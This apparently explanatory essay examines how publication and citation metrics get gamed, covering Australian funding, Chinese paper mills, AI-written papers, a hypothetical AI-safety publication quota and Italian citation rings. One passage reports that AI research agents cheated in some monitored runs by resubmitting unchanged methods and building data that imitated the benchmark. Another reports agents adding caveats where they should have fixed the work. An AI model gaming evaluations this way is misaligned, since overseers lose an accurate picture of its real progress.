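Universities began reporting their publications in 1993. Their share then grew in all four groups of journals, but fastest in the group with the least impact, where papers may be easier to publish. Butler expected this, because an article in *Nature* earned a university the same amount as one in an obscure journal.

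She tested several other explanations. Reforms in 1988 had turned colleges and institutes of technology into universities, but these new universities accounted for less than a third of the additional papers. Staff numbers had risen, though no faster than before. The formula didn't apply to hospitals, government agencies or the national research organisation CSIRO, and their output shows no similar turning point. Within the universities, the bottom quarter grew fastest in every field except medicine and health, where the third quarter grew slightly faster.

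Butler also cited Spain, where researchers had received bonuses since 1989 for publishing in prestigious journals and national output had risen above its earlier trend. But *Introduction: Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, a critical review of research on science policy, reports that Osuna and colleagues later compared researchers in the bonus scheme with a control group and concluded that the scheme could not be credited with the increase.

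The response also varied between universities, although all were funded by the same formula. Output grew faster in the second period at 24 of the 28 universities in Butler's table, and at 15 of those 24 it grew most in the bottom quarter of journals. Butler contrasted the University of Queensland, which emphasised quality, with the University of Western Australia, which emphasised quantity, as Harzing (2017) recalls in *Australian research output in Economics & Business*. Queensland's indexed output rose by 88% between 1988–92 and 1996–2000, and Western Australia's by 65%. Queensland's growth was spread fairly evenly over the four groups of journals, while Western Australia's was by far the fastest in the bottom group. This comparison covers only two universities, but Queensland's emphasis on quality evidently didn't prevent it from publishing more.

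### The dispute over quality

For more than a decade, people cited Butler's work as the standard proof that counting papers damages research. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected her conclusion. They found that Australia's share of world output and the quality of its research had both risen after the new funding system began. Even when they reconstructed Butler's data, they had trouble finding the decline she had reported. They argued that any effect of the funding on quality was positive.

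The *Journal of Informetrics* published several replies. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked why they differed. According to the *Introduction* to the later review, others, including Aagaard and Schneider, Gläser, and Hicks, objected that the evidence could not support a causal claim in either direction.

Australia fell from sixth to tenth place between 1988 and 1993, but publications did not enter the formula until 1995. *Australian Science* (1996), a government study by the Bureau of Industry Economics, described an abrupt downturn in relative impact since the late 1980s. It was written before the formula could have had much effect on citations. Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea had similar declines without Australia's formula. Australia was unusual mainly because its decline affected 15 of 20 scientific fields, compared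 with nine in the average country.

The Bureau considered many possible causes of the decline but could not settle on one. Some of the decline seemed to come from countries with weaker research systems catching up. The Bureau also found that citation rates tended to be higher where researchers published more papers each, and that papers per researcher had fallen in Australia. Both findings are the opposite of what one would expect if a large increase in papers had lowered the average citation rate.

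Butler's answer on timing was that a wider culture of evaluation was to blame as well as the formula. In 2017 both she and Hicks also pointed out that universities can anticipate incentives. This is plausible, since the two universities she compared had adopted their policies in the late 1980s. But it makes her explanation harder to test, because almost any decline in the period can be attributed to a cause with no definite starting date.

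LabOnline reported that Australia's citations grew in line with its publications between the mid-1990s and 1999, although the country had not regained the ground it lost in the late 1980s. A series that starts in 1988 therefore shows a decline, while one that starts after the formula was introduced shows stability at worst. Longer series also give papers time to collect citations and universities time to adjust, but they include other changes. In 2008 alone, according to Harzing, the index added 700 regional journals, of which 52 were Australian, more than from any other country. In any series that runs past that year, Australian output rises partly because the index covers more of it.

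The choice of indicator also matters, because average and total impact can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country publishes 400, 300, 200 and 100 papers in the four groups of journals, from top to bottom, with averages of 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations per paper. If its output grows at the rates Butler found, it will publish 1,367 papers instead of 1,000. Average citations fall by 6%, from 4.9 to 4.6, but total citations rise by 28%. The top group also gains more papers than the bottom one because it was larger at the start, so the doubling at the bottom doesn't mean that most of the additional papers were weak. This resolves only part of the dispute, since van den Besselaar and colleagues claim that quality rose as well as total impact.

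Evidence from smaller studies is mixed. Campus Morning Mail reported in *Ranking on research output it's harder than it looks* that Gu and Blackmore found science researchers at three unnamed Australian universities published more without moving to lower-status journals. In economics and business, however, Harzing found that Australia ranked fourth in the world for number of papers but 19th for citations per paper in both 2004 and 2016. She thinks the reward for quantity is the most likely reason, but she also lists heavy teaching loads and scarce grants in business and management. She admits that a formula covering all fields doesn't readily explain why this one did so badly.

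Of Butler's findings, the rise in volume is the best supported. University output rose sharply in the 1990s, in all fields and fastest in low-impact journals, while output from other research organisations showed no similar change. The formula probably explains at least part of the rise, though nobody can say how much. Her claim that it lowered the impact of Australian research is much weaker, because most of the fall she reported happened before the formula was introduced. The opposite claim, that the formula improved quality, has the same attribution problem. For a regulator, the problem is that experts were still arguing 20 years later about whether the research had got better or worse, despite the large rise in the count.

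### Why the count stayed

The government doubted the measure well before the academic dispute. The education minister, David Kemp, wrote in a discussion paper of June 1999 that it had probably stimulated "an increased volume of publication at the expense of quality" and proposed dropping it. The universities' representative body objected that no other measure of quality would work across the whole sector. Butler showed that many of its members also had money at stake. Publications determined 10% of the Research Quantum overall, but more than half the universities, especially smaller ones, received a larger share of their allocation that way, and one received over 40%. The government kept the measure, and within three years each publication was worth three times as much. AI companies that did well under a publication quota would have the same reason to defend it.

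Norway tried to avoid the problem when it linked funding to publications in the early 2000s. Its model gives more points for work in leading journals and publishers, which account for about a fifth of the world's publications in each field. It also divides the points among co-authors' institutions. Schneider, in *Publications or Citations*, says the designers knew of the Australian case and wanted to stop researchers from publishing more with less effort. Norway's international output has since risen considerably, but its citation impact has risen very little. Schneider and colleagues argued elsewhere that the extra points for leading journals had helped Norway avoid Australia's growth in low-impact journal publications. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) replied that their own evidence contradicted the claim that the Norwegian model worked better. Britain instead limited how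 many papers each researcher could submit for assessment.

### Salami-slicing

Salami-slicing, or splitting one study into several articles, is the easiest way to raise a publication count without fabricating results. At the 2002 rate, an Australian university received A$3,307 for a study published as one article and A$9,921 for the same study published as three. The researchers had to write three introductions and respond to three sets of reviewers, but they did not have to run another experiment. A book counted as five publications, so an author could still raise the count by publishing the chapters of an eight-chapter book as eight separate articles.

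A flat payment per publication rewards universities for splitting one study into several papers, because each part earns as much as the whole study would have. Three thin papers earn three times as much as one thorough paper, even if they appear in weaker journals. Paying by quality could remove this advantage if assessors noticed how little each paper contained. Citation counts are a less reliable safeguard because later authors may cite all three papers instead of one.

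Butler's results are consistent with slicing, but she measured output and journal impact, not slicing itself. The growth in output could also have come from academics who had rarely published before, from weak studies that would once have gone unpublished, or from researchers who resubmitted rejected papers to less demanding journals. Her figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the growth came from slicing.

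Detecting slicing requires comparing papers with each other. The usual signs are shared authors and overlapping samples, such as two medical papers that report the same number of patients from the same hospital over the same months. Shared data are another sign, especially when two papers use the same control group or repeat the same table. If papers in a field get shorter on average as their number rises, slicing may be widespread, but this is weak evidence because journals also shorten papers by imposing page limits or moving details to appendices.

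Software can find many of these overlaps, but a person has to decide whether each one counts as slicing. A long-running health survey can properly support dozens of papers on different questions, and AI researchers often test different ideas on the same public model. Any measured rate of slicing therefore depends on how much overlap the investigators allow. It also depends on how openly authors describe their samples, and those who want to hide a split have a reason to be vague.

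One reasonable defence of short papers is that they spread results sooner. If a safety team finds a serious flaw in a widely used model in March, other developers are better off reading about it in April than in December with a complete account of its causes and possible remedies. Short papers are also easier to review, and a junior researcher may need one to show for a year's work.

Papers form a real series, rather than a sliced study, if each addresses its own question and readers can judge the answer without results the researchers already had but left out. Suppose a company trains a model to behave deceptively and tries four methods of detecting the deception. If it runs all four tests in the same week and publishes a separate paper on each, it has sliced the study, because the main question is which method works best and readers can't answer that from any single paper. If the first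 method fails, and the team spends six months finding out why and designing a second, two papers are justified even though they use the same model. The team should cite the first paper in the second and state that the model is the same, so that nobody mistakes two tests on one model for independent evidence from two models.

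## Paper mills and AI-written papers

Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or mass-produced papers, or authorship of them. Academics who split one study into three papers still have to do the study, which limits how far they can raise a publication count, but a paper mill's customers don't have to do any research. Many of these customers have been in China, where a single paper could earn its author more than a year's salary. AI systems have recently become able to produce a complete paper, including the experiments, for a few dollars.

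### Cash for papers in China

Around 1990, the physics department of Nanjing University began paying its researchers $25 for each paper in a journal indexed by the Web of Science database. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) reports that Nanjing then led Chinese universities in indexed papers for seven years running in the 1990s, and that others copied its policy. The paper covers 168 such policies from 100 universities, with rewards from $30 to $165,000 for one paper. The averages below come from 40 universities that had a policy throughout the period.

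| Journal | Average reward, 2008 | Average reward, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 |
| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 |
| *Journal of Documentation* | $1,082 | $1,408 |
| *PLOS One* | $1,096 | $984 |
| *LIBRI* | $650 | $484 |

University professors earned about $8,600 a year on average, and newly hired ones about $3,100. The reward for a paper in *Nature* was about five years' pay for an average professor, and the reward for one in *PLOS One* was nearly four months' pay for a new professor. The actual ratios were higher, because the salary figures are adjusted for China's lower prices and the rewards are not.

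Under many early policies, universities paid the same for every indexed paper. From 2005, more and more universities tied the reward to the journal's rank, and some stopped paying for papers in weaker journals. Zhejiang University paid $600 for a *PLOS One* paper in 2010 and nothing in 2015. But the universities with the smallest budgets, those outside the two national elite programmes, paid the most. In 2016 they paid an average of $1,661 for a *PLOS One* paper, compared with $401 at the top universities.

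China's indexed papers rose from 13,134 in 1995 to 232,070 in 2013. Quan and colleagues call publication rewards a success because of this growth, but research spending grew more than 30-fold over the same years, and they did not test whether universities with higher rewards published more. They give clearer evidence of how rewards can shape a career. One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal, nearly all reporting new crystal structures, and collected more than half of the university's publication rewards between 2004 and 2009. Quan and colleagues criticize him for repeating a quick kind of study instead of attempting longer projects, but they don't accuse him of fraud.

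### Doctors who needed papers

Chinese teaching hospitals require indexed papers from the doctors they hire and tie promotions and bonuses to further papers, according to *The Association of Attending Physicians’ Publications and Patients’ Readmission Rates*. A doctor with a full load of patients can hardly do good research as well, as the review *How to fight fake papers* points out, and some doctors buy papers instead.

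The editorial *We need to talk about authorship* reports that companies offered ghostwritten papers for $10,000 in journals with an impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations per recent paper) of 1 to 2. The *Journal of Documentation* is in that range, and universities paid an average reward of about $1,400 for a paper there, so anyone buying a paper only for the reward would have lost most of their money. Buyers probably wanted promotion, so the requirement to publish for promotion may have supported the trade more than cash rewards did.

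The mills' output is hard to measure because successful fakes look like ordinary papers. *Fake publications in biomedical science* used warning signs to estimate that mills produced 107,800 fake biomedical articles in 2023, or 5.8% of the total. That is 19 times as many biomedical papers as journals retracted that year. Chinese hospitals produced 69.8% of the papers with warning signs in 2020. A warning sign doesn't prove a paper is fake. Other estimates of the fake share range from 1% for the whole literature to 5–10% at two journals.

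Retractions fit this pattern. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a report that about 8,200 of the roughly 9,600 papers retracted by the publisher Hindawi had at least one author at a Chinese institution. None of these figures separates the effect of the incentives from other causes, such as weak enforcement. Still, hospitals are where one would expect to find paper mills' customers if promotion requirements were driving demand.

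### The ban of 2020

China banned cash rewards for publications in 2020. In a survey published in 2024, 53.7% of residents (doctors in specialist training) at 17 hospitals in southwest China admitted to at least one form of research misconduct, and 49.0% admitted to falsifying or fabricating research material. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites the survey as a sign that the problem has persisted. One survey in one region can't show whether misconduct rose or fell after the ban, but it suggests that the ban was not enough to stop misconduct.

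One likely reason is that researchers still needed papers after the ban ended the cash rewards. The same review suggests that a national programme to build world-class universities keeps researchers under intense pressure. If doctors were buying papers mainly to get promoted, ending a $1,400 reward would not have changed their incentives much.

### How similar an AI company would be

A research mandate would put AI companies in a position somewhat like the doctors'. They would have to produce research that isn't their main business, which would take time from work they value more. The person checking would also find it much easier to confirm that a paper existed than to judge whether it was any good.

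The comparison with hospital doctors doesn't hold for leading AI companies, because they are able to do real research. Many of the doctors had neither the time nor the training to do research, so they could produce only fake papers. A leading AI company employs hundreds of capable researchers and owns the chips they need, so it can afford to comply honestly. Fraud would also be riskier for it, since many employees would have to keep the secret, and some of them took the job because they care about safety. A large developer is therefore unlikely to buy papers from a mill, but a smaller company with no safety team would be in much the same position as the doctors.

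But a company could avoid most of the effort without fabricating anything. It sells, or at least uses, systems that can run an experiment and write it up, and a paper produced this way adds as much to a publication count as one by its best researchers.

### Mass-produced papers from public data

Paper mills can also use real data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group can take a respected public database and correlate its variables with one another until a result is statistically significant. The paper looks credible because the data are real.

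Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, looked for papers of this kind based on NHANES, a survey of the health and diet of Americans. NHANES recruits about 10,000 people every two years, and its latest round has more than 700 variables. They searched for papers that linked one factor, such as vitamin D, to one condition, such as depression. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. Research on health databases in general grew much more slowly.

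Language models can't have started this increase, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, when researchers must already have written most of that year's 33 papers. Free software that downloads and analyses NHANES data automatically was already available. The steeper growth in 2023 and 2024 fits the spread of language models much better, but the counts don't show how many authors used one. Of the 316 papers from 2021 to 2024, 292 had a lead author in China, compared with 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020. Nearly all of this growth came after China banned cash rewards.

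Many of the findings are probably false. Testing every pair among 700 unrelated variables would take 244,650 tests, and about 12,200 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers that each linked a different factor or set of measurements to depression. Only 13 of the links remained significant after they corrected for the 28 tests. Some authors also used only part of the data without explaining why. Two papers linked the same measure of inflammation to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although NHANES had the relevant data for 1999–2020.

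Even so, 147 journals with an average impact factor of 3.6 published these papers. A regulator who counted only papers in indexed, peer-reviewed journals would have accepted every one. The manuscripts have also overwhelmed the editorial process at some journals, according to Byrne and Stender (2025) in *More science friction for less science fiction*.

AI safety has similar raw material. Anyone can download dozens of language models and dozens of benchmarks for deception, bias or resistance to attack. A company that tested 50 models on 40 benchmarks would have 2,000 results to write about, even if it had no research question. Some of those results would be useful, which makes it difficult to write a rule that excludes them.

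### What AI agents can produce

NHANES papers follow a template, so they are weak evidence of whether AI can do original research. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tried to find out with its AI Scientist system, first presented in *The AI Scientist* (2024). The system proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs the code for the experiments, drafts the paper and reviews it. A later version produces a paper in anywhere from a few hours to just over 15.

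*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes an AI system that writes research papers. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 on average, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The result is weaker than it sounds because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team had hand-picked the three papers from a larger number. The team also judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. However, the system ran on models from 2025, which are now well out of date.

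In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with newer models. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

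The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours and wrote papers about negative results. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. The human graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

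Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity. That possibility matters more for a publication quota than the main result does, because a company trying to meet the quota would pick those questions.

They also explain why blind peer review is poor evidence of what such systems can do. When papers cost little to produce, a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. A company under a quota could do the same, and a regulator who counted acceptances would not see the failures.

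### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, nearly as many as the 744 safety papers that the three leading machine learning conferences accepted in all of 2025. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

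The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Counting manuscripts instead of families would nearly double OpenAI's measured output, although nobody had split up results to meet a target.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it, and that it revised 14 others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician wrote that a colleague found the paper on a favourite problem so hard to follow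 that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Others were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era for mathematics, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians will need much longer to work out which results matter, and their conclusions won't change the count of 722.

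### What a quota would cost

Suppose a law requires a company to publish 100 safety papers a year. In a study described below, Anthropic researchers paid human safety researchers $150 an hour, which would be about $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. If each researcher writes half a paper a year, as in the example of the invented company with 1,000 researchers, a paper costs $600,000 in staff time alone.

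Agents are far cheaper. Those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues spent roughly $1,000 to $1,250 of their $3,000 per paper, not counting GPUs. Simpler systems cost even less. *NanoResearch* (2026) measured $6.04 per research topic for the second version of the AI Scientist, including GPU time. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reported 31 cents per manuscript for its own system in bioinformatics. A company could have another AI system improve its papers over five rounds of revision, with new experiments, for about $65 per paper, according to *AppliedScientist* (2026).

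| How the company gets its papers | Cost per paper | Cost of 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own researchers write them | $600,000 | $60 million |
| It buys them at the price reported in China | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Agents work on each for six days | $1,000–1,250, plus GPUs | $100,000–125,000, plus GPUs |
| The AI Scientist writes them and another system revises them | $71 | $7,100 |
| The AI Scientist writes them | $6 | $600 |
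| The cheapest system writes them | $0.31 | $31 |

These prices come from different fields and the papers differ greatly in quality, so only the orders of magnitude mean much. Even so, a company could meet a quota that was supposed to cost $60 million for less than the price of a laptop, though the cheapest papers might embarrass the company if published under its name.

Requiring acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue would still leave generated papers much cheaper than research done by people. The cost per accepted paper is the cost per submission divided by the acceptance rate. If reviewers accepted only one in 100, the company would need 10,000 submissions, which would cost about $710,000 to generate and revise, just over 1% of the cost of doing the research with people. If three reviewers spent four hours each on every submission, they would spend 120,000 hours, or 60 working years, unless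 they had language models write the reviews too. Most of the work created by the quota would then fall on reviewers outside the company.

### When cheap research is real research

Research that costs little can still be valuable. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer, took the company's claim to mean that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, but noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many failed attempts it had paid for. If a company could make safety discoveries at that price, a regulator should want more of them, and a rule against AI-written research would do harm.

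*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that AI agents could do safety research. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small language models, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them against several benchmarks and learning from one another's scores. A separate program disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

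For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains largely carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to propose one method and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

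Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so the work on one fault cost at most $960, again excluding GPUs. The agents also had to write a short paper on each method before testing it. At about 150 methods for each of the ten faults, that makes roughly 1,500 papers. Anthropic could have counted each one toward a publication quota if it had added the results and found somewhere to publish it. Chen and colleagues instead judged the project by how it reduced the ten faults.

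Campbell's law still applies when research is judged by such outcomes. Agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 monitored runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise. A regulator who rewarded progress on a published list of benchmarks would also draw effort away from problems that have no benchmark, such as how to supervise a system whose work people can't judge.

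The best way to tell a real result from an imitation is with a test that its producer could not prepare for. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents and fixed the description of each method before anyone saw its score. The researchers who wrote the NHANES papers, by contrast, could choose their years and variables after looking at the data.

A regulator would also need to know how many attempts a company had made. Suchak and colleagues had to consider all 28 tests for links to depression together to tell that 15 of the links were doubtful. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how selective the release was. A company under a mandate could log every study its agents started, just as it could log the computing power they used.

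A company's use of its own findings is harder to fake than publication or citation counts. Chen and colleagues had another Claude model apply the approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored close to the released one on ten known faults. This was an experiment limited to those faults, so it provides little evidence about overall safety. But a developer that changes a product's training because of a paper risks its own money on the paper's claim, which it is unlikely to do for a paper written to fill a quota.

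All of these checks cost more than producing a paper with the cheapest systems. In mathematics, where a computer can check the work, *Beyond the Library* (2026) put the cost of translating seven research papers into Lean at $13,681 at standard model prices, or almost $2,000 each. Most safety research has no equivalent of Lean. The closest substitute is an expert who knows the question and can spend days on a single paper. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because they needed such experts.

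## Italy and mathematics: citation thresholds and citation rings

A regulator that used citation counts would not have to pay those experts. Researchers choose what to cite as they work, databases record their choices, and a generated paper that nobody finds useful should get few citations. But authors can also agree to cite one another. Italy made citation thresholds part of academic promotion in 2012. In mathematics, citation manipulation became common enough that the best-known list of highly cited researchers dropped the whole field for two years.

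### The Italian thresholds

Under a 2010 university reform, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor in Italy first needs a national qualification called the habilitation. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) describe the process in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*. In the sciences and engineering, the evaluation agency looks at a candidate's number of journal articles, number of citations and h-index. Researchers have an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. In the first round, a candidate for full professor had to beat the median of current full professors on two of these three measures, and five referees then decided among those who passed. Two of the measures depend on citations, so apart from a few exceptions in that round, nobody could qualify on publications alone.

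The agency counted self-citations, which are citations from a researcher's own later papers. Suppose the median h-index is 9, and a candidate has nine papers with more than ten citations each and a tenth paper with eight. The candidate's h-index is also 9, which isn't enough. If the candidate cites the tenth paper in their next two articles, their h-index rises to 10.

A citation ring is a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their citation counts. For example, an author who wants two more citations could get them from a colleague and cite that colleague's work in return. Rings are harder to spot than self-citation because each member's self-citation rate can stay normal.

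To get around this problem, Baccini and colleagues measured citations within whole countries. They counted a citation as domestic if the citing paper and the cited paper each had at least one author in the country. A country's inwardness is the percentage of its citations that are domestic:

inwardness = 100 × domestic citations ÷ all citations

If a country's papers receive 1,000 citations, 200 of them domestic, its inwardness is 20%. If its researchers then add 150 citations to one another's work, 350 of 1,150 citations are domestic, and inwardness rises to about 30%.

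Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with ten other rich countries.

| Country | Change in inwardness, 2000–2008 (percentage points) | Change in inwardness, 2008–2016 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | +1.82 | +8.29 |
| Germany | +1.69 | +5.47 |
| United Kingdom | +1.45 | +4.40 |
| Netherlands | +2.00 | +3.54 |
| United States | +0.14 | +2.87 |
| France | +1.57 | +2.68 |
| Average of all 11 | +1.24 | +3.98 |

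Italy's inwardness rose in parallel with that of Germany, France and the United Kingdom until about 2009, then rose faster. By 2016 it was 30.7%, and Italy ranked second of the 11 countries, up from sixth in 2000. Italy also had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields.

A fairly small number of additional citations would produce this. If Italy's inwardness had grown as fast as Germany's after 2008, it would have reached 27.9%. About 4% more citations, all domestic, would account for the difference, or about 7% if the baseline is the average of the other ten countries.

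### Did the thresholds cause it?

Baccini and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. International collaboration raises inwardness, because a French-Italian paper counts as domestic for both countries. But Italy's collaboration rate was low and did not rise unusually. Italian researchers might also have narrowed their interests to topics that mostly other Italians studied, but it would be odd for this to happen in nearly every field at once and in no other country. They concluded that self-citation and citation rings were the most likely cause.

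This argument works by ruling out other explanations, so it depends on having considered all the plausible ones. As Baccini and colleagues note, countries that publish more also cite themselves more, simply because they produce more of the citing papers. The habilitation also rewarded publishing more articles. If Italian output grew faster than other countries' as a result, inwardness would have risen even if nobody changed how they chose references.

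Arts and humanities and the social sciences are among the 23 fields where Italy's inwardness rose most, even though the habilitation did not count citations in those subjects, but research outputs, books and articles in leading journals. Baccini and colleagues advise caution about these fields because the database covers only part of Italian work in them.

Inwardness began to rise faster slightly before the new rules, but the rules could still have contributed, because each year's figure includes later citations to papers published that year. For example, if an author cited their own 2009 paper in 2012, that citation raised the figure for 2009.

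Studies of individual researchers provide better evidence about the cause. Baccini and colleagues cite Seeber and co-authors, who studied four research areas and found that scientists who needed the habilitation cited themselves significantly more after 2010. They also cite Scarpa and co-authors, who found an unusual peak in self-citation among Italian engineers in 2013, at the time of the second round. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, followed more than 15,000 Italian professors and controlled for other influences, such as how many earlier papers each professor could cite. They estimated that self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average after the habilitation began.

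*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputes that self-citation rose and credits the evaluations with increasing the impact of Italian research. It compares career-long data with data for 2017 alone, using a database of the world's most-cited scientists. These scientists are the least likely to have needed help reaching a threshold, so the comparison is a poor test of what candidates near the median did.

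The thresholds probably led many Italian academics to cite themselves modestly more. The evidence for rings is weaker, because the country-level figures can't separate rings from self-citation and the studies of individuals looked only at self-citation. It is also unclear how much the research itself got worse. An unnecessary reference wastes little time, but it makes citation counts less informative.

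Campbell had recommended combining several imperfect indicators, and Italy combined three, then had experts vote. Baccini and colleagues take the result as evidence that using several indicators is not enough to prevent gaming. That seems right for this design, where the same citations raised two of the three measures.

A safety research mandate could easily exclude self-citations, but colleagues can cite each other, so it would have to exclude every citation from the same company. The invented company publishes 40 safety papers a year. If each of this year's papers cited ten of last year's, last year's papers would average 10 citations without any from outside the company. If the average safety paper gets 8 citations, that is a normalised citation impact of 1.25. Excluding the company's own citations would reduce this to zero, but the mandate would still count citations between two companies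 that agreed to cite each other.

### How a small group can reach the top in mathematics

Mathematicians publish fewer papers than most scientists and cite fewer papers in each, so a few extra citations can move a paper a long way up the rankings. Suppose a paper in a small field needs 30 citations to be in the top 1% for its year. Ten authors who each write five papers a year will produce 100 papers in two years. If each paper cites five of the group's earlier papers, the resulting 500 citations are enough to lift 16 uncited papers into the top 1%. In a field where the top 1% starts at 300 citations, the same group could not lift even one uncited paper into the top 1%, because 100 papers can cite it only 100 times.

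Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science database, publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers based on papers in the top 1% by citations. The number of researchers a university has on the list affects its place in the Shanghai ranking of world universities. Agricola, Heller, Schilders and colleagues (2025) examined the 2019 list in *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, a report for two international mathematical bodies. China Medical University in Taiwan had the most mathematicians on the list, with 11 compared with Stanford's three, although it had no mathematics programme. Agricola and colleagues also cite press reports that some Saudi universities paid Spanish scientists to falsely name the universities as their main employer, which could raise a university's ranking without affecting anyone's citations.

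Docampo (2026), in *The Signal and the Noise*, counted papers in the top 1% of mathematics by institution over a longer period.

| Institution | 2000–2004 | 2010–2014 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 42 | 60 | 35 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 18 | 35 | 37 |
| King Abdulaziz University, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 41 | 84 |
| Huzhou University, China | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| China Medical University, Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 124 |

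Universities can improve quickly for good reasons, so Docampo also looked at where the citations came from. He divided each researcher's citations by the number of papers that contained them. For 80% of mathematicians with more than 20 papers in 2015–2024, this ratio is between 1.1 and 1.6, so a paper citing them usually cites one or two of their works. In one of his examples, 57 papers cited one researcher 316 times, or 5.5 times each. Another researcher had more than 12,000 citations, with an average of 3.3 per citing paper.

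Some of the citing papers are unrelated to the work they cite. Docampo found a review of membranes for absorbing carbon dioxide that cited one mathematician 20 times and another 35 times, although both were known for functional analysis, a branch of pure mathematics. It cited their work in sentences about gas, liquid and the cost of membranes. A paper on bacterial biofilms during the COVID-19 pandemic cited one engineering researcher 17 times, including for articles about grinding titanium alloys.

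### Clarivate drops mathematics, then brings it back

In November 2023, Clarivate left mathematics out of its list. Agricola and colleagues quote the company's explanation that low publication and citation rates made the field "more vulnerable to strategies to optimize status and rewards". *Phony Math Citations* (Simanaitis, 2024) quotes a report by Catanzaro in *Science*, which described cliques of mathematicians in China, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere who had artificially raised their colleagues' citation counts.

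Mathematics returned to Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers in November 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025), Clarivate removed papers by researchers it had excluded the year before and applied its other tests to every field. These tests look for excessive self-citation, unusual citation within groups, retractions for misconduct and implausibly high output. Clarivate also asked Docampo to check its proposed mathematicians with his own algorithm, and the results of the two methods agreed. Mathematics was still a category in the list that Clarivate (2026) released on 18 November, after adjusting the filters to what is normal in each field.

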